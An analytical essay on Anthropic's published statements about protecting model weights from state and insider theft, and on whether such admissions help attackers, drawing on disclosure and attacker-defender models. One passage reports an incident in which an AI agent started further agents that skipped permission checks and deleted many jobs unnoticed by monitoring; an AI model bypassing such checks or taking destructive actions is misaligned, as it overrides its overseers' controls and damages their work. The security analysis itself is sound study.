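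One control in the announcement, a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, was absent from the outline. Anthropic called its version "preliminary". It expected the limits to become low enough over time that even a thief who had broken deep into the company's systems would find it very difficult to get the weights out before someone noticed. So in May 2025 the company had a limit in place, but strong protection from it was still a goal. Anthropic also promised more work on the threat from sophisticated insiders. In the longer accompanying report, it conceded that its first implementation "will almost certainly not be perfect".

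It is hard to judge from the policy how much testing supported the claim. To meet the standard, Anthropic had to develop plans for audits, which it expected to include regular independent attacks by expert testers. It also expected to need 5 to 10 per cent of its employees on security or closely related work. But the policy did not specify what the tests had to show, such as that testers could not extract the weights within a given time. Under version 2.2, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decided whether the evidence was good enough. "Highly protected" was therefore a judgement by the company's leaders about the kinds of attacker they had chosen to consider, although they had to share that judgement with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company.

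### The policy since February 2026

Under version 2.2, Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without protections that kept the risk acceptable, and to delete a model's weights if it could not secure them to ASL-3 by any means. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced this structure with a table that lists the company's own plans in one column and its recommendations for the industry in another. Anthropic writes that it cannot "unilaterally and unconditionally commit" to following the recommendations.

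Later amendments kept that division. Version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026, lists protection against states in its recommendations column for two kinds of model.

The first kind of model could stand in for the experts whose scarcity now holds back the development of new chemical or biological weapons. For these models, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers are unlikely to cause a catastrophe with stolen weights, which "would likely mean security roughly in line with RAND SL4". In the column for its own commitments, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to a wider range of misuse. It doesn't mention states there or explain how far ASL-3 falls short of SL4.

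The other kind of model could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or double the pace of AI progress in a way that seems likely to continue. The recommendation again mentions SL4, this time with reference to users backed by "top-tier states". It also includes protection against malicious insiders with the highest level of access, including the chief executive. The May 2025 amendment removed these insiders from ASL-3. In its own column, Anthropic plans "moonshot" research into unprecedented security against the best-resourced attackers. It also plans to keep complete logs of its AI development, which AI systems would search for problems, including suspicious behaviour by staff.

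According to Anthropic's policy page, the company had launched the moonshot projects by 2 April 2026 and had replaced the goal of launching them with more detailed goals. This is progress on a research programme, but it does not show that the weights are now harder for any state to steal.

The choice of SL4 is puzzling if the aim is to stop top-tier states, because SL5 is the level meant to withstand their top-priority operations. A model that could replace a leading laboratory's researchers seems like a target to which a state would assign its best people. However, Anthropic ties the level to the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by a credible safety regime, so SL4 might be enough if the leading states had all joined such a regime. If none had, the same reasoning would point towards SL5, which the policy never mentions.

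In announcing its new policy, Anthropic (2026) argues that the protections it once envisaged for its most capable models might be impossible without collective action. To show the scale of the problem, it cites RAND's 2024 judgement that SL5 was out of reach. But the policy recommends SL4, a lower level that RAND did not judge out of reach. RAND's judgement supports the claim that a company can't stop every state operation by itself, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic will not commit to the level it recommends to everyone else.

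A more charitable reading is possible because the old policy left its upper levels largely undefined, and Anthropic had expected that the most advanced models might need more than ASL-4. SL5 is a reasonable guide to what those upper levels could have required. SL4 would also be a large step for a company that must serve customers around the clock. The announcement would have been clearer if Anthropic had said which parts of SL4 it could not build alone.

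Anthropic's main argument for the change is about competition. If one developer stops to build better defences while others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one loses its influence. This could justify declining to commit to SL4 even if SL4 were feasible. The argument would fail if the defences could be built without much delay. Anthropic reports that it managed ASL-3 on its own and at reasonable cost, but warns that this may not hold at higher levels.

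The recommendations do have some consequences. Anthropic promises to delay development as needed if it has or will soon have a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The delay would last until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make such arguments, it promises to match them. Either promise could in practice require something like SL4, but Anthropic admits that it will often know too little about its competitors to tell whether the conditions apply.

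Version 3.4 also no longer sets out which attackers ASL-3 covers, as version 2.2 did. Anthropic still uses "ASL-3" for protections now in place, and the changelog still records the exclusion of insiders, but the policy refers readers to the May 2025 announcement for the protections themselves. Readers who want a current statement of who is excluded have to consult the Risk Reports.

### What the Risk Reports add

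Anthropic must now publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report has to describe the company's security measures and how effective they are, and estimate the risk that remains. If a model has reached the relevant threshold, the report must also discuss whether Anthropic believes it meets its own recommendations for the industry. These reports should therefore eventually show how far Anthropic is from SL4.

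The executive summary of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) mentions weight security in only one phrase, which lists "controls to prevent theft of model weights" as part of ASL-3. The summary doesn't specify which attackers the controls are meant to stop, and the report has an appendix on the controls. The company rated the risk that individuals or small groups would use its models to make known weapons as "very low but not negligible", and the risk for new kinds of weapon as low "but with substantial uncertainty".

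The second rating bears on the reason Anthropic gave in 2025 for excluding states. The company judged that Claude Opus 4.6, its best model at the time, could not yet help well-resourced groups produce new chemical or biological weapons. As long as that is true, a state that stole the model would gain little help with such weapons. But Anthropic was clearly less sure of this judgement than of its other ratings, so its reason for excluding states is at least as uncertain.

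The summary also shows that Anthropic's level of weight protection varies by model. In February 2026, Opus 4.6 had ASL-3 protection, while Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model still in wide use, had only ASL-2. A claim about ASL-3 therefore can't be used to judge how well the company guards Sonnet 4.

Anthropic published a risk report on 14 August 2026 with an appendix on weight security. According to a summary on the cybersecurity blog ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), ASL-3 is designed to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. Sophisticated insiders and state attackers with novel chains of zero-days are out of scope. The blog reports that Anthropic also says no frontier developer, including itself, currently meets the bar of stopping such attackers.

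If the summary is accurate, that last statement is an admission that Anthropic now expects it could not stop a targeted state attack. In 2025 a reader could have supposed that the company might well stop one but had declined to promise that it would. Anthropic had excluded these attacks on the grounds that the theft would make little difference, a reason that would have weakened as its models improved. The reason it now gives is that nobody can prevent the theft, and better models make that more worrying.

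The summary is in the blogger's words, not Anthropic's, so small differences from the 2025 list deserve little weight. For example, the summary excludes states with novel zero-day chains, while version 2.2 excluded any state programme that specifically targeted the company. Read literally, the summary would put an intelligence service that phishes engineers with ordinary tools back in scope, but it is at least as likely that the blogger shortened the sentence.

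The claim about other developers is harder to assess, because Anthropic cannot inspect the defences of Google or OpenAI as it can its own. RAND's judgement about SL5 does not settle whether the claim is true. The August report seems to set a lower bar, since states can also use zero-days in the standard operations that SL4 is supposed to stop. Anthropic may be right, and its security staff presumably talk to their counterparts elsewhere. Still, its statement about its own protection deserves more trust, because it is an admission against Anthropic's interest, and the claim about rivals makes that admission less damaging.

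The appendix lists ten controls, including limits on outgoing data, approval by two people for access to weights, and hardware security keys. Others block sensitive operations from unapproved locations and require administrators of the cloud systems to log in again every hour. Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten but redacted the caveats and did not indicate which six controls they apply to. Several of the controls match those of May 2025. Most of them would also hinder a state to some extent, even though state attackers are out of scope, since an intelligence service that steals an engineer's password would still need a second person's approval.

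The August report also bears on how complete such controls are. ai.rud.is recounts an incident in which an Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started further agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic's automated monitoring covered neither the employee's use of AI nor the agents, and staff discovered the agents only because of the deletions. Nobody stole anything, and Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the agents from skipping the checks. But its after-the-fact monitoring still did not cover all employees and all use of sensitive clusters. The appendix lists "centralised monitoring" as one of its ten controls, and the incident is a reason to ask how much of the company that monitoring covers.

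In another case, contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get a key to several models, including the powerful Mythos Preview, which they used for about two weeks in April 2026. Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of learning about it. The contractors could send requests to the models but never reached the weights, so this was not a failure of weight security. It shows that people at a partner firm can gain unauthorized access to models without a state's resources.

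Anthropic also expects its weights to become harder to protect. It is adding computing power from several providers whose security varies in quality, which gives attackers more places to try. It thinks that AI models are improving faster than defences, and that attackers will benefit. It also expects its protections against misuse to make theft more attractive, because stricter customer checks and barriers to training a copy from its models' answers make it harder to get an unguarded model in other ways. If Anthropic is right, controls that were adequate in 2025 may not be adequate a year later against the same list of attackers.

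### Sorting the statements

Statements about weight security can explicitly exclude certain attackers, name a security target without saying how close the developer is to it, give a general assurance, or leave the matter out. Anthropic's statements fall into all four categories, depending on the document and the kind of model.

| Kind of statement | Anthropic's document | Content | Recommended, planned or in place |
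|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit exclusion | Version 2.2 of the policy (May 2025) | No claim to stop targeted state programmes or insiders with access to weights | Limits of the protection put in place that month |
| Explicit exclusion with an admission | August 2026 Risk Report, as summarised by ai.rud.is | Neither Anthropic nor any other frontier developer can stop states with novel zero-day chains or sophisticated insiders | Limits of the protection now in place |
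| Target without present status | Version 3.4 of the policy (July 2026), industry column | Roughly SL4 for two kinds of highly capable model | Recommended |
| Target without present status | Version 3.4, company column on automated research | Research into security against the best-resourced attackers | Planned; projects launched by April 2026 |
| General assurance | February 2026 Risk Report, executive summary | "Controls to prevent theft of model weights" | In place, strength not given |
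| Silence | Version 3.4, company column on new weapons | ASL-3 or better, with no word on states | Planned |

Anthropic recommends SL4 and has begun research that might help it get there, but it does not expect its current protection to stop a determined state. Quoting only the industry column could wrongly suggest that the company is heading for SL4, while quoting only the August report could wrongly suggest that it has given up on defending against states.

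For other developers, the presence of a section on weight security reveals very little. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, reports that eleven companies' policies cover weight security. Nine set thresholds for dangerous capabilities: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Magic and G42, none of which is Chinese. METR also warns that some of the policies differ substantially despite their common elements. Such a count doesn't distinguish a company that lists the attackers it can't stop from one that merely promises strong security, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI or Google DeepMind, for instance, makes an admission like Anthropic's.

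The policy quoted earlier admits a limit in wording that reads like an assurance. It promises to make theft extremely difficult for non-state attackers and "eventually" for states, which implies that states may not yet find it extremely difficult. It doesn't describe the operations that states might use. Anthropic's 2025 list is longer and sounds more alarming, but it may well describe a better-defended company.

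## What the admission tells an attacker

An intelligence officer who reads that a developer's protections will probably not stop certain states can conclude that the defence has an upper limit, and also a lower one, because the developer expects to stop the attackers it did not exclude. The weights are presumably worth guarding. If the exclusion mentions a particular way in, that way may be less well guarded than others, and if the wording is new, something may have changed. These conclusions help a thief most when they would change how an intelligence service goes about the theft and the service could not easily reach them from other sources.

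### From the most useful inference to the least

The most useful thing an attacker can learn from an exclusion is a weak route. Since May 2025, Anthropic's ASL-3 standard has excluded employees with access to the weights from the attackers it covers. A foreign intelligence service could infer that it should recruit one of them instead of attacking the network. Anthropic's explanation of the change mentions the "relatively small number of employees" who might be capable of stealing a model, so the service also learns that it should look for only a few people.

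An attacker learns less from the exclusion than it might seem. Bribery and planted job candidates are on RAND's public list of attack routes, and any competent intelligence service would already know of them. The exclusion also doesn't mean that there are no controls, since Anthropic already required several people to approve access to the weights. A more specific admission can be more useful to a thief. For example, according to ai.rud.is, Anthropic acknowledged in August 2026 that there was a gap in its monitoring of sensitive clusters.

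The upper limit of the security claim is the next most useful detail to an attacker. It helps an intelligence service judge whether an operation is feasible, but doesn't show how to carry it out. A service learns more from a claim that excludes OC4 attackers than from one that excludes only OC5, because RAND had already judged in 2024 that no developer could stop OC5.

A change in wording is harder to interpret. A company might narrow its promise because its engineers found the old one hard to keep, or only because it reconsidered which thefts matter, which is the explanation Anthropic gave in May 2025. An outsider can't tell which from the text. The published record also lags behind events. Anthropic promises to keep its practices in line with its latest Risk Report or to report noteworthy changes, generally in a later one. It publishes these reports every three to six months, and each may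 describe the situation up to 30 days earlier. An attacker who relied on the reports might therefore not learn for about seven months of a weakness that appeared just after one report's cut-off date.

The lower limit mostly saves a state some effort. If the developer can probably stop criminals who use well-known tools, a state has little reason to try those tools, especially as a failed attempt might alert the company. A criminal group that believes the claim has a reason to choose another target. For models that could help people with basic training make known weapons, Anthropic promises "equally or more robust measures over time", so readers can expect that lower limit to last.

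Of the things a state could infer from the exclusion, the model's value is the least useful, because the state has better ways to estimate it. Developers protect models with dangerous capabilities more strictly, so announcing SL4 for a new model would hint at what it can do. But Anthropic's Risk Reports already have to discuss whether its models have crossed its capability thresholds, and a state can often buy access to a model and test it. The exclusion can even suggest that the weights have little value to a state, which was Anthropic's reason for excluding states in 2025.

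### Why a class reveals less than a route

An intelligence service already knows roughly how many people and how much money and time it can commit. If a developer writes that it can't stop operations of that size, the service learns that it has a fair chance. It still has to find an open route into this particular company, and RAND lists 38 candidates. Naming the route would shorten that search and could also show the service whom to recruit or which equipment to prepare, making the operation cheaper and harder to detect.

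The distinction is less clear when a developer uses a public standard to describe the class of attackers. An intelligence service that reads "we are at SL3" can look up the eight routes that RAND scored as likely infeasible for anyone below OC4, and suspect that the company has no specific defence against them. "SL3" therefore reveals more than "we do not expect to stop leading states", even though both describe the same attackers. This probably helps the best services little, because they already have these methods and would have considered them anyway. It could help a less experienced service more if it is still deciding which methods to develop. RAND's table is a less reliable guide to what Anthropic has left unguarded, because ASL-3 is not the same as SL3.

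### An invented example

Suppose a state plans one operation against a developer. The numbers in this example are invented. The operation would succeed with probability 0.8 if the developer is at SL3, 0.4 if it is at SL4 and 0.1 if it is at SL5. The state doesn't know the developer's level, so it weights each probability by how likely it thinks that level is.

One service has good sources and puts the three levels at 85, 14 and 1 per cent. Its expected chance of success is

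$$0.85 \times 0.8 + 0.14 \times 0.4 + 0.01 \times 0.1 \approx 0.74.$$

Another service knows much less and puts them at 40, 40 and 20 per cent, which gives 0.50. If the developer then publishes an admission that implies SL3, both services' estimates become 0.80. The admission moves the well-informed service's estimate by 0.06 and the poorly informed one's by 0.30.

However, an exclusion may not imply SL3. It may rule out only SL5, or a developer at SL4 might publish the same words because it is still testing its defences and does not want to promise too much. The table shows the results if every SL3 developer, half of all SL4 developers and no SL5 developer would publish the admission.

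| What the service learns | Well-informed service | Poorly informed service |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| The developer is not at SL5 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| An admission that half of SL4 developers would also publish | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| An admission that implies SL3 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The poorly informed service could have got to 0.60 just by reading RAND's judgement that SL5 was out of reach. The clearest possible admission from the developer would then add 0.20.

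The example also treats the two services as equally capable, but a service that has spent decades building access to foreign networks is likely to be both better informed and better at stealing. If the poorly informed service had only half the chance of success at every level, the admission would raise its estimate from 0.25 to 0.40. The services that learn the most from an admission are therefore likely to be the least able to use it.

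An admission of this kind can't push either estimate above 0.80, because it only shifts belief among the three levels. But an intelligence service that learned of a specific route, such as an administrator in debt or a cluster with no monitoring, might succeed against the same SL3 developer nine times out of ten.

### What silence conveys

These figures compare what the service believes after the admission with what it believed before. But a developer that doesn't make the admission would usually say nothing, and the service can draw conclusions from that silence too. Those conclusions depend on which other developers would have spoken.

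If no developer discussed its security level, silence would carry no information, and the poorly informed service's estimate would stay at 0.50. If every SL3 developer admitted its level, silence would point to SL4 or SL5, and the estimate for a silent developer would fall to 0.30. An SL3 developer would then gain by keeping quiet, so it would keep admitting its level only if something compelled it to. Economists have mostly studied the opposite case, in which the strong have a reason to disclose their strength and the weak would like to be mistaken for them.

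*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a monopolist who sells boxes of apples, each holding between zero and 100. The seller knows how many apples are in a box, and buyers know that he knows. He can be vague about the number but can't lie. If he says the box holds at least six apples, buyers should conclude that it holds exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they should conclude that the box is empty. Buyers can work this out by understanding his motives, without any past experience of him.

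The same reasoning applies to developers that want attackers to think they are strong. Suppose each can prove its security level at no cost and the poorly informed service is watching.

1. While everyone is silent, the service puts every developer at 0.50. A developer at SL5 can bring this down to 0.10 by proving its level, so it does.
2. The silent developers are now at SL3 or SL4 with equal probability, and the service's estimate for them rises to 0.60. A developer at SL4 can bring its own figure down to 0.40, so it speaks as well.
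3. Only developers at SL3 are still silent. The service puts them at 0.80, exactly as it would if they had admitted their level.

If this is right, an SL3 developer hides nothing by staying quiet, and the admission gives attackers no new information.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesman who may conceal facts about his product but not misreport them. The buyer responds with what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", assuming that anything withheld is very unfavourable. If the salesman says that the product meets or exceeds a standard, the buyer may infer that it exceeds the standard by little, if at all. A service could likewise read "SL3 or better" as SL3.

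In another version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only a few facts. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst of those. A sceptical reader of a list of ten security controls would likewise assume anything missing from the list is no stronger than the weakest control on it. This assumption would underrate a developer that leaves out a good control to keep it secret.

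### Where the argument from silence fails

Many sellers keep quiet about quality. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a research review, lists the reasons for this among the main theoretical questions. Grossman and Milgrom acknowledged that their results need strong assumptions, and most of those do not hold for weight security.

Readers must be able to check what the sender claims. Grossman contrasts a count of oranges, which anyone can verify, with a doctor's claim to be the world's best ulcer doctor, which nobody can verify, partly because "best" is unclear. "Highly protected", Anthropic's phrase for ASL-3, is closer to the doctor's claim. "SL4" is more precise, but an outsider could verify it only by examining details that a company at that level has to keep secret. If nobody can prove anything, readers can't infer anything about strength from silence, and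 their estimate stays at 0.50.

Grossman suggests a warranty for such cases. A seller who can't prove that a car is well built can promise to pay if it breaks down, and buyers will distrust anyone who offers less than full cover. This works only if both sides can observe the breakdown. Since the victim of a secret theft may never find out about it, a promise to pay after a theft would reassure few people.

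An admission of weakness needs much less proof than a claim of strength, because a developer rarely gains by pretending to be weaker than it is. It might do so to lure intruders towards decoy weights, but this would alarm its customers. So an attacker can believe a developer that admits to being at SL3, even though a developer at SL4 can't convincingly claim to be stronger. The attacker then learns a lot from an admission and little from silence, which is the opposite of what the argument from silence implies.

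Proof must also do the developer little harm. The lecture slides *Disclosure models* (2025) explain that a developer with good news may stay silent if the harm from proving it would outweigh the benefit. For a developer at SL4, that harm includes whatever an attacker could learn from the proof. In the example, proof would lower its figure by 0.20, from 0.60 to 0.40. If the developer thinks the necessary details would help attackers by more than that, it stays silent. The service then can't tell it from a developer at SL3 and puts both at 0.60.

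Readers must be able to notice when the sender is withholding something, a condition that Milgrom calls extreme. Anthropic partly meets this condition by promising to disclose the existence of each redaction in its public Risk Reports and aiming to give a brief reason. But it may redact for legal reasons, to protect trade secrets or privacy, or to keep dangerous information from the public. A company with excellent defences would have some of the same reasons, so an attacker can't treat every redaction as a sign of weakness.

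The condition that developers know how strong their own security is fits weight security worst. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, examined why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not affect their firm's future earnings. *Certification Design with Common Values* summarises the relevant result, which is that if some sellers don't know the quality of their goods, sellers of poor goods can hide among them. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives the example of a test that is sometimes inconclusive. Sellers announce good results but say nothing about bad ones, hoping buyers will assume the test was inconclusive.

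Suppose that half the developers at each level don't know which level they have reached, and that the others can prove theirs. The silent ones are then everyone who doesn't know, plus those who know that they are at SL3. The poorly informed service should put a silent developer at

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.50 + 0.2 \times 0.80}{0.5 + 0.2} \approx 0.59,$$

where 0.2 is the share of developers that are at SL3 and know it.

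Half may be too low for the upper levels. A developer can learn that its security is weak from a single successful break-in by its own testers. But no number of failed attempts can show that it would withstand a thousand people working for years, because no tester can mount an operation that large. Even the experts RAND consulted disagreed about what it would take to stop the best attackers. Developers that know how secure they are will therefore more likely have found weakness than strength, and many of the strong ones have nothing definite to announce.

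A strong developer may also stay silent by choice. *False Modesty* (Harbaugh and To, 2005) argues that when readers have their own information about a sender, the sender who only just qualifies for a piece of good news has the most reason to announce it, so announcing it can make a sender look mediocre. The paper tests this on academics' use of the titles "Dr" and "Professor" in voicemail greetings and course syllabi. Research by Bederson and colleagues, cited by Bond and Zeng (2018), found something similar among restaurants, where those with the highest hygiene ratings did not disclose them but those just below did. An intelligence service with its own sources is likewise an informed reader, so a developer with a very good reputation might reasonably leave it to draw its own conclusions.

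Finally, the reader has to be sceptical enough of silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) describes experiments in which senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, as the theory predicts, but many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Intelligence services get some feedback, because they try to break into companies and find out how hard it is. Legislators and customers rarely learn whether a silent developer had weak security, so silence may mislead them more than it misleads intelligence services.

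The argument from silence therefore gives a developer little reason to claim that attackers learned nothing from its admission. In the invented numbers, the poorly informed service's estimate for a silent developer would be between 0.50 and 0.60, so an admission that raises it to 0.80 still moves it by 0.20 to 0.30. The well-informed service learns little from the admission either way, because it never relied on what developers published.

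### Knowing that others know

Publication can affect even a service that learns nothing new about the defence. Suppose two rival services have each found out through their own agents that a developer is at SL3. When the developer publishes the fact, neither has to revise its estimate of 0.80, but each now knows that the other knows, and that the developer knows too. A prominent public statement comes close to making the fact common knowledge, which means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

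Each service can draw new conclusions from this. A developer that knows about its weakness is probably working on it and may be watching the places where it expects a thief. A rival service that knows about the weakness may be planning the same theft. An officer who learned of it from a secret source can now quote a public document in a meeting without putting the source at risk. Any of this might change what a service decides to do, but an estimate of how likely the theft is to succeed includes none of it.

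## Whether the admission makes an attack more likely

The case against publishing an admission is that it invites thieves. If a developer writes that its protections will probably not stop certain states, one of those states may try something it would otherwise have left alone. For this to be true of a particular attack, five premises have to hold:

1. The attacker reads the admission and believes it.
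2. The admission raises the attacker's estimate of its chance of success.
3. The higher estimate changes the attacker's decision.
4. The attack would not have come anyway.
5. Silence, or a stronger claim, would have deterred it.

An intelligence service that wants AI models will almost certainly read what the leading developers publish, and it has little reason to doubt a company that admits a weakness. But it may not learn much from a new admission if it has already read several like it. Brundage notes in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, written soon after OpenAI released GPT-4.5, that AI companies already acknowledge that they cannot keep out sophisticated states. Some describe such protection as a long-term aim, and others do not aspire to it.

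An admission raises a low estimate more than a high one. In the invented example of a state planning one operation, an admission that implied SL3 raised a well-informed intelligence service's estimate from 0.74 to 0.80 and a poorly informed one's from 0.50 to 0.80. Whether either increase matters depends on what the operation costs and what the weights are worth to the state.

### When a higher chance changes the decision

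Suppose a state attacks if

$$pV > C + qL,$$

where $p$ is its chance of success, $V$ the value of the weights to it, $C$ the cost of the operation, $q$ the chance of being caught and $L$ the loss if caught. Bier (2005), in *Choosing What to Protect*, uses a similar rule in a model of terrorist attacks. Her attacker strikes only if the chance of success times the value of the target exceeds an opportunity cost, which can include the resources spent, expected retaliation, lost goodwill or foreign aid, and the value of attacking somebody else instead.

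If the state is sure that nobody will catch it, $q$ is zero, and the state attacks whenever $p$ is greater than $C/V$, the cost as a share of the value. The admission then changes the state's decision only if $C/V$ lies between its old and new estimates of $p$.

| Cost as a share of value | Well-informed service | Poorly informed service |
|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | Attacks either way | Attacks either way |
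| 50% to 74% | Attacks either way | Attacks only after the admission |
| 74% to 80% | Attacks only after the admission | Attacks only after the admission |
| Above 80% | Does not attack | Does not attack |

If 100 possible operations had costs spread evenly from nothing to the full value of the weights, the admission would change 6 decisions by the well-informed service and 30 by the poorly informed one. The well-informed service would go ahead with 74 of the operations whatever the developer published.

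Nobody outside the services knows how the costs of attacks are distributed, but RAND's figures suggest that many are low. A standard operation by a leading service (OC4) costs up to $10 million, and OpenAI reportedly spent $78 million on training GPT-4. If the thief saves the training cost, the operation costs at most about 13 per cent of what the weights are worth, and the service would attack with or without the admission. The admission would matter to the poorly informed service only if the weights were worth between $12.5 million and $20 million to it. Training cost is only a rough guide to value. A state that can't buy enough chips to train its own model might pay much more, and one whose companies are only a few months behind might pay less.

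The decision may be closer for a top-priority operation (OC5), which can cost up to $1 billion. Brundage says Stuxnet, the attack on Iran's uranium enrichment plant, reportedly cost about that much, and expects training runs to cost more soon, if they don't already. If a model's weights are worth $1.5 billion to a state, a billion-dollar operation costs 67 per cent of their value, and the poorly informed service would go ahead only after the admission. But a state that can mount such an operation is much more likely to resemble the well-informed service, which would have gone ahead anyway.

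A less explicit admission has less effect. If half of the developers at SL4 would publish the same words, the range in which the admission matters shrinks to 74–77 per cent for the well-informed service and 50–67 per cent for the poorly informed one.

The rule is too kind to the admission in two respects. It treats the cost as fixed, although a service that learns that its target is at SL3 can plan a smaller operation than it would against SL4. It also ignores timing. Developers that admit a weakness often add that they are working on it, and a service that expects better defences in two years has a reason to strike now. The theft might have come anyway, but later, and with a lower chance of success. (Most of that hurry would come from the announced improvements, which a developer could publish without any admission.)

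### Changing the target

Even the leading states can run only a few OC5 operations, and a small intelligence service may have only one capable team. Both have to choose among targets, and an admission can affect that choice without causing an attack.

Suppose two developers hold equally valuable weights, and the poorly informed service has already decided to attack one of them. It estimates a 0.50 chance of success against either, so it chooses at random. Then one developer publishes an admission that implies SL3. The service now puts its chance there at 0.80 and attacks that developer. The invitation argument is therefore correct for the candid developer, but the total number of attacks hasn't changed.

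The number of successful thefts may still rise. If the other developer is also at SL3, the operation succeeds with probability 0.80 whichever developer the service targets. If the other developer is at SL4, choosing the target by coin toss would have led to a theft 60 per cent of the time. The admission raises this to 80 per cent because the service now targets the weaker company. Redirection is therefore harmless to the public only when the developers are about equally exposed.

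If both developers publish the same admission, the service again chooses between them at random. Anthropic reportedly said in August 2026 that no frontier developer could stop states with novel zero-day chains. A service that believes this has no more reason to attack Anthropic than to attack a rival. The same statement about Anthropic alone could have made it a more likely target.

All of this depends on attacks being scarce. Bier assumes that the attacker can strike only once, perhaps because the attempt uses up its resources or exposes it. This assumption fits OC5 operations fairly well but OC4 operations badly, because RAND estimates that a leading state can run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year. That is enough to try every leading developer several times, so a developer would not avoid attack by keeping quiet about the exclusion.

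Redirecting an attacker can also help the defender. In Bier's model, a target can be "too secure" because extra protection pushes the attacker towards something more valuable. Anthropic guarded Claude Opus 4.6 to ASL-3 in February 2026 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 only to ASL-2. An intelligence service with one attempt might choose the model that is easier to steal, and losing Sonnet 4 would presumably do less harm. Admitting a gap can therefore draw an attacker away from the most dangerous weights, though that would be a poor reason to leave Sonnet 4 exposed.

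Bier also compares one defender who protects every target with separate defenders who each protect their own. Separate defenders spend too much, because each counts an attack that moves to a neighbour as an attack avoided. A developer deciding whether to publish an admission has the same bias. If silence only sends the thief to a competitor, it benefits the company but does little or nothing for the public, so the developer will probably overestimate the danger of publishing.

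### What defenders gain from secrecy

Several researchers have modelled when a defender should hide its defences. They mostly designed their models for terrorism or ordinary computer security, so their conclusions apply to weight theft only where the same assumptions hold.

Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, begins with two contradictory slogans, "there is no security through obscurity" from computer security experts and "loose lips sink ships" from the Second World War. In Swire's model, whether to disclose a weakness depends on how much disclosure helps attackers, by showing them something they would have missed, and how much it helps defenders, by teaching them to fix it or alerting more of them. Secrecy is best when attackers gain a lot and defenders little, as in most military settings. Openness is best in the opposite case, which advocates of open-source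 software consider the usual one. When both gain a lot, defenders need a way to share the information among themselves, and when neither does, it can be public. As Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) points out, the model ranks these effects as high or low without putting numbers on them.

In Swire's terms, an admission that names only a class of attacker gives attackers little help. In defense, a developer looks more like an army than an open-source project, because it knows who its defenders are and can order them to fix a vulnerability without disclosing it publicly. So if publishing the admission improves security, it must do so mainly through people outside the company.

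Swire also argues that secrecy works best against a first attack and loses its value once attackers can probe easily and often. Weight theft involves both situations. A state can test a company's login pages and its employees' alertness to phishing every day, so secrecy about those won't last. It may meet a hardware limit on outgoing data only once, during the theft, when a surprise could ruin the operation. Aitel (2004), of the security firm Immunity, objected that Swire treated computer security too much like physical security, since people notice a stolen chair but may not notice a hack. This objection weakens the case for secrecy about the outer defences further, because a state can learn from probes that the developer never notices.

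*What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001), an earlier draft, adds communication among attackers to the factors that matter. Hobbyist hackers may trade discoveries, but rival intelligence services have good reasons not to. A weakness that one service finds can stay secret from the others for years unless the developer publishes it. Secrecy about details is therefore worth more against states than Swire's examples of firewalls and mass-market software suggest.

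*Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson, 2007) contains the best-known result in favour of openness, which is that a defender prefers attackers to see how it has allocated its defences. Bier had explained why in her 2005 report. A defender whose choices are visible can still choose what it would have chosen in secret, and it may do better by showing attackers that the most valuable targets are well guarded, so that they turn to less damaging targets or give up.

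The defender in the model gains because it has protected the right things and can show it, so its gain doesn't support the admission. Bier adds that a defender who has left valuable targets exposed might well prefer secrecy. A developer that can't stop states from taking very valuable weights may be in that position.

Other assumptions fit only in part. The model assumes that each dollar spent on a target reduces the risk a little less than the one before. But much of weight security can't be divided into small increments. Half a hardware limit on outgoing data, for example, protects nothing. Bier's example of an indivisible defense is the air marshal. An airline can't put a fraction of a marshal on every flight, so if there aren't enough marshals for all flights, it is better to hide which flights have one. By the same logic, a developer should hide which employees it is about to test for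 integrity and which copies of the weights are decoys, but it could safely announce that it uses both measures.

Her attackers also know what each target is worth, and how much they want it doesn't depend on how well it is defended. But decoy weights work only because a thief may not know which file is real. And some hackers enjoy breaking into well-defended systems, so a boast would attract them more than an admission would. That enjoyment is unlikely to matter much to an intelligence service.

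Models in which the defender knows something the attacker doesn't are closer to weight theft, and they are less favourable to openness. In Powell's *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability* (2007), a defender knows which of its sites is weak. Spending more there makes the site safer but may also reveal that it was weak. Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz write in *Modeling secrecy and deception in a multiple-period attacker–defender signaling game* (2010) that Powell's defender ends up allocating its resources without regard to vulnerability, so that attackers learn nothing. A developer could likewise word the exclusion the same way for all its models, whether or not one of them has a particular problem.

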